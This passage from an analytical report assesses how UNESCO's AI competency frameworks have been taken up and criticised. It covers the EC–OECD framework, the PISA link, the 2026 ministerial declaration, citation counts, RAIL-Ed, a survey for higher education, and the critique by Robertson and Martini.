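The review draft of the European Commission and OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) identifies what it took from other sources, which the Chinese ministry did not do. It credits UNESCO's two frameworks with influencing its "focus on global relevance and implementation". UNESCO's work also prompted its drafters to consider separating what students should learn from how teachers can support it. The draft lists UNESCO among the sources for its definition of AI literacy and cites Miao's publications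 on ethics and on the teacher's role.

They credited other organisations with more of the design:

- The European Commission's digital competence framework for citizens influenced both the content and the structure.
- The American non-profit Digital Promise provided a foundation for the way the drafters define competences.
- AI4K12, an American initiative that lists five "big ideas" in AI, informed the technical parts.

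This is the best documented acknowledgement of UNESCO's frameworks by an independent body, but it is quite modest. The drafters cited the frameworks, which had some influence on their general approach, but they did not adopt UNESCO's grid. They also included ethics in every competence, whereas UNESCO treats it as a separate aspect.

The final version moved slightly closer to UNESCO's framework in some ways and slightly further from it in another. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that each competence now has expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and UNESCO's framework also has three levels. The drafters also want learners to be able to decide when not to use AI, which UNESCO covers under problem scoping. But they renamed the draft's domain of "designing AI" as "shaping AI", which sounds less like UNESCO's technical aspect of AI system design.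 Rowe attributes the changes to a consultation with more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries, and refers to earlier frameworks only in general terms.

The OECD can also get ministries' attention in a way that UNESCO can't, because it runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The framework complements a new PISA assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029 (Sheridan, 2026, *New AI Literacy Framework*). PISA results are public and let governments compare their schools with those of other countries, whereas nobody will publish a ranking of countries by UNESCO's twelve cells. A minister who expects a poor PISA result in 2029 therefore has a reason to bring lessons into line with the OECD's competences beforehand.

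This will matter most in countries that take the test, some of which are also UNESCO's partners. Cambodia's education minister asked UNESCO for help with the technology for PISA. A ministry in that position could train its teachers with UNESCO's framework and prepare its pupils for the OECD's test. The two are similar enough to combine, but a ministry with little time would have good reason to put the test first. This pressure is still a forecast, since the AI assessment is an addition to the core tests in reading, mathematics and science and has no results yet.

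### The 2026 ministerial declaration

UNESCO is seeking a stronger commitment through political agreement. At its Digital Learning Week in September 2026, ministers and appointed representatives from 23 countries adopted a declaration on protecting education as a common good in the age of AI. *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (Mu, 2026) summarises its eight priority actions, some of which go well beyond Miao's grids. The signatories are to work out the full cost of an AI system before they adopt it, including exchange-rate risk and the cost of leaving it later. They also promise to build up their ability to evaluate and monitor AI systems in education and to stop using them when necessary.

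Other actions are close to what Miao had been advising. The signatories support AI literacy for learners and teachers, and they treat teacher training as a precondition for using AI in schools. Miao uses almost the same words in his slides, where he lists training and support as "a precondition for effective AI in education". The signatories also want AI to suit children's age and development, but Mu reports no minimum age and doesn't mention either competency framework.

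Ministers signed the declaration on behalf of their countries, which gives it a different kind of authority from the five documents, whose authors speak only for themselves. But the 23 countries are fewer than half of the fifty or more that Miao counts as working on frameworks, and UNESCO hosted the meeting where they agreed the text. If a signatory later switched off an AI system because it had failed an evaluation, or delayed one until its teachers had been trained, that would show the declaration had an effect.

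## How have universities and researchers used and criticised the frameworks?

By Miao's count, researchers have cited his unit's documents more than 3,000 times. A few have adapted the teacher framework for a particular group of teachers, and others only list it as a resource. In 2026 two sociologists of education argued that UNESCO's frameworks marginalise teachers.

### The citation counts

Miao's slide ranking UNESCO's documents by downloads lists more than 1,300 citations for one document and more than 1,800 for another. Judging by the rankings, the lower count is almost certainly for the 2023 guidance and the higher one for one of the three older documents, from 2019, 2021 and 2022. The 2021 guidance is the most likely of the three, because it is a general introduction that almost any paper on AI in education could cite.

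Neither citation count is for a competency framework, although Miao's claims about national adoption concern the frameworks. He also doesn't name the index he used. Google Scholar includes many theses, preprints and reports that Scopus and Web of Science leave out, and it usually gives a much higher total.

An academic citation may reflect only slight use of a document. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, cite the 2023 guidance six times in their introduction, always alongside at least one other work and for points as general as AI tools changing faster than curricula. Bai (2025), in *Overview and summary of AI competency framework for teachers*, only describes the framework for readers of an academic journal. A citation index would count each of these papers once, just as it would count a paper attacking UNESCO.

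None of this shows what a ministry did. Citations in official texts, like the one in Zhejiang's frameworks for teachers, are better evidence, but scholarly indexes mostly don't cover such texts.

### Milestones at Johns Hopkins

Miao's main example from a university is *From AI Literacy to Leadership*, a set of milestones from Johns Hopkins University in the United States for people who teach in the health professions. Miao describes it as "building on the UNESCO framework". American medical training already uses milestones to describe what doctors should be able to do at each stage. UNESCO's three levels suit that format, and the title suggests a similar progression from basic literacy to a more senior role.

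Miao lists the milestones under "institutional or domain-specific adoption". "Domain-specific" is the safer description, because his link leads to Johns Hopkins's catalogue of staff publications, and a paper by staff doesn't commit the university to using the milestones. If the university required them in staff training or used them in promotions, that would be institutional adoption. The French University of Egypt's training for lecturers is closer to that.

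Miao's other examples are harder to assess. He lists the CoDesignS AI Framework, which concerns education for sustainable development, and course materials for master's and doctoral programmes, but doesn't name any of the programmes.

### RAIL-Ed

Hossain and colleagues propose a framework for training future and current schoolteachers, called Responsible AI Literacy in Education (RAIL-Ed), and explain in more detail how it relates to UNESCO's work and what they think UNESCO's lacks. They first reviewed 67 publications from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all covered knowledge, skills and ethics substantively, but only 73% did so for equity and 60% for agency, meaning people's capacity to decide for themselves whether and how to use AI. RAIL-Ed has six "pillars", which the team compares with UNESCO's aspects as follows.

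| RAIL-Ed pillars | Aspect of UNESCO's teacher framework |
|---|---|
| Technical fluency; critical evaluation | AI foundations and applications |
| Human–AI collaboration; contextual awareness | AI pedagogy |
| Ethical reasoning; empowered agency | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI |
| No single pillar | AI for professional development |

The comparison covers the aspects but not the 15 competencies. The pillars come from the review and from four theorists, including the educators Paulo Freire and John Dewey. The table therefore shows that the two frameworks are compatible, but not that one grew out of the other.

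Hossain and colleagues still want a new framework because, in their view, UNESCO's sets out what teachers should be able to do but not how they learn to do it. They also find it too general about generative AI. For example, a teacher who asks a chatbot for test questions has to judge whether the questions reproduce protected material, contain bias or include errors that look plausible. They also want prompt-writing to be a core skill, and cite a study in which most trainee teachers wrote broad prompts without a clear structure.

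The point about prompts seems fair. Miao's summary of the teacher framework's goals covers operating and comparing AI tools but doesn't mention prompts. The omission may be deliberate, since he wants students to be co-creators of AI tools, "not only passive prompters".

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Hossain and colleagues say that established frameworks predate the widespread use of large language models, which is true of the 2021 guidance but not of the 2024 teacher framework. They also say that existing frameworks have largely overlooked blind reliance on AI, but one of UNESCO's goals at the Acquire level is for teachers to understand that overreliance undermines thinking skills and human agency.

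Like UNESCO's framework, RAIL-Ed divides teachers' progress into three levels, which it calls Emerging, Competent and Advanced. Hossain and colleagues say they have not tested their framework, so there is little reason yet to think that it explains teachers' development better than UNESCO's grid.

### Reading lists

Some universities and researchers only recommend the frameworks as reading. One university library guide does little more than reproduce a description of the framework by Miao and Cukurova. EdPrepLab, an American network of teacher-education programmes, lists the same framework as a "Tool" in its online library, with a short summary. Both entries circulate the framework and may lead to its use later, but neither adapts it or sets a rule for lecturers or students.

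In *Thematic Working Group 5*, an international group of 18 researchers and educators (Webb, Bower and colleagues, 2026) lists UNESCO's two frameworks among four sets of resources for developing AI literacy. They then identify what such frameworks have in common, including technical knowledge, ethics and a human-centred view. But they take their definition of AI literacy from two academic papers and the European Commission and OECD draft, without citing UNESCO. They also warn about "static frameworks" that do not change with practice and research. UNESCO's frameworks could become static if nobody revises them.

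Adorni (2025), in *Cyber Humanism in Education*, argues that the global frameworks, including UNESCO's, give limited guidance on what to do in a classroom, especially in higher education. This criticism is harder to answer for universities, since UNESCO wrote both of its frameworks for schools. He also says that such frameworks rarely give learners and teachers a say in how AI systems are designed and governed. This is only partly true of UNESCO's, because the highest level of the teacher framework includes the skills to help write or amend ethical rules.

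### The extension to higher education

Miao has started to fill this gap. In his June 2026 keynote he presented two grids for higher education, one for teachers and one for students. He also presented a survey in which 1,178 higher-education teachers from 68 countries evaluated 18 competencies: the 15 from the framework for schoolteachers and three new ones on using AI for research.

| Aspect | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
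|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | 92% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Ethics of AI | 97% | 97% | 95.6% |
| AI foundations and applications | 93.6% | 94% | 87.5% |
| AI pedagogy | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AI for research | 85.2% | 85.4% | 82.4% |
| AI for professional development | 85.3% | 84.7% | 80.1% |

Miao gives a second, slightly higher figure for each research competency, between 85.2% and 88.2%, without explaining the difference. He also doesn't say how the teachers were recruited, what question they answered or what the percentages measure, though they look like approval rates. Recruitment matters because teachers who came through UNESCO's own events or mailing lists would probably be more interested in AI than their colleagues and more favourable towards UNESCO. The sample averages only about 17 teachers per country, too few to draw firm conclusions about most of the 68 countries.

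Teachers could approve all 18 competencies without ever using one, because nobody seems to have asked them to give up time, drop other training or choose between competencies. Asking which five competencies belong in a two-day course would be more informative. Miao's validation of the school framework for teachers has a similar weakness. Among policy-makers and curriculum developers, each of the five aspects received between 18% and 21% of the responses, which is roughly what would happen if most people ticked all five.

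The differences between the ratings are more useful than their general level. Support was strongest for ethics and weakest for professional development. RAIL-Ed and Guangdong's framework also don't treat professional development as a separate pillar or area. Governments and universities that adapt the grid may well treat it as a way of delivering the other areas.

The grid Miao presented after the survey results also differs from the one the teachers rated. Only two of the 18 competencies, AI-inspired ideation and AI for discoveries, have exactly the same name in both. In the new grid, "embodied explainability" replaces "ethical principles" and "reflexive compliance" replaces "safe and responsible use", although both old items had 97% approval. Miao may have made these changes in response to the teachers' comments, but the approval percentages don't necessarily apply to the new wording. A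 university would have adopted the grid only if it used the grid in, for example, a training course or its examination rules.

### Are teachers pushed to the margins?

In *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, Robertson and Martini object to the overall direction of the frameworks. They studied both UNESCO frameworks and the one from the European Commission and OECD, as they explain in *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions.

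Susan Robertson and Michele Martini used text mining, in which software looks for patterns in large amounts of text, and network text analysis, which maps the connections between words. This can show how central different people and ideas are to a document. They interpreted the results using the sociologist Bob Jessop's theory that institutions favour some actors and strategies over others.

They conclude that the frameworks adapt society to generative AI when they should adapt the technology to society. In their account, students constantly exchange information with AI systems and produce knowledge with them. Teachers mostly monitor this process and no longer guide learning, while schools are left to make compliance look legitimate.

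Robertson and Martini also argue that schools become places where companies test AI and extract value from its use, but they direct this charge "particularly" at the European Commission and OECD framework. In an earlier article, *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push to test*, Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025) objected to that framework's links with TeachAI, a project whose advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. UNESCO's teacher framework also has a link to a company, TAL Education Group, which helped to fund it. But the charge of extraction fits UNESCO less well, because Miao tells governments to check how an AI tool collects and exploits users' data, and the business model behind it, before they approve it for schools.

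Couture and colleagues also counted words in the 2025 draft of the European Commission and OECD framework. They found 442 mentions of AI, about 126 of learners and students, and only 10 of teachers. The count doesn't cover UNESCO's documents, and any text about what pupils should learn, including UNESCO's student framework, will probably mention pupils more often than teachers.

The teacher framework is a better test of the claim about teachers, and much of it contradicts Robertson and Martini. One of its principles is protecting teachers' rights. At the Deepen level, teachers learn about the risks of having no accountable person in teaching, assessment and school management, and about how human accountability relates to their rights. They also learn to design lessons that use AI, guide students through them and redesign them afterwards, which goes well beyond monitoring.

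Other passages support the critics. In a description of the framework reproduced in the library guide, UNESCO writes that AI has already turned the teacher–student relationship into a "teacher–AI–student dynamic", so teachers' roles need to be re-examined. This treats the arrival of AI as settled and leaves teachers to adjust. The framework also gives teachers more duties than powers. They learn to judge tools and use them responsibly, but Miao's summary of its goals includes no right to refuse a tool that their school has bought.

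Miao gave his keynote three months before Education International published the sociologists' summary, so he was not replying to them. He shares some of their concerns and warns on one slide that AI can threaten teachers' agency and rights. He proposes training teachers and having governments regulate the tools, whereas Robertson and Martini doubt that such frameworks protect teachers at all.

Which of them is right could depend on how a country adapts the framework. Teachers learn to help write ethical rules only at the Create level. A ministry that adopted only the Acquire level would teach teachers to use AI carefully, but would not prepare them to help decide how schools use it. Robertson and Martini's criticism would then fit the national version better than UNESCO's original.
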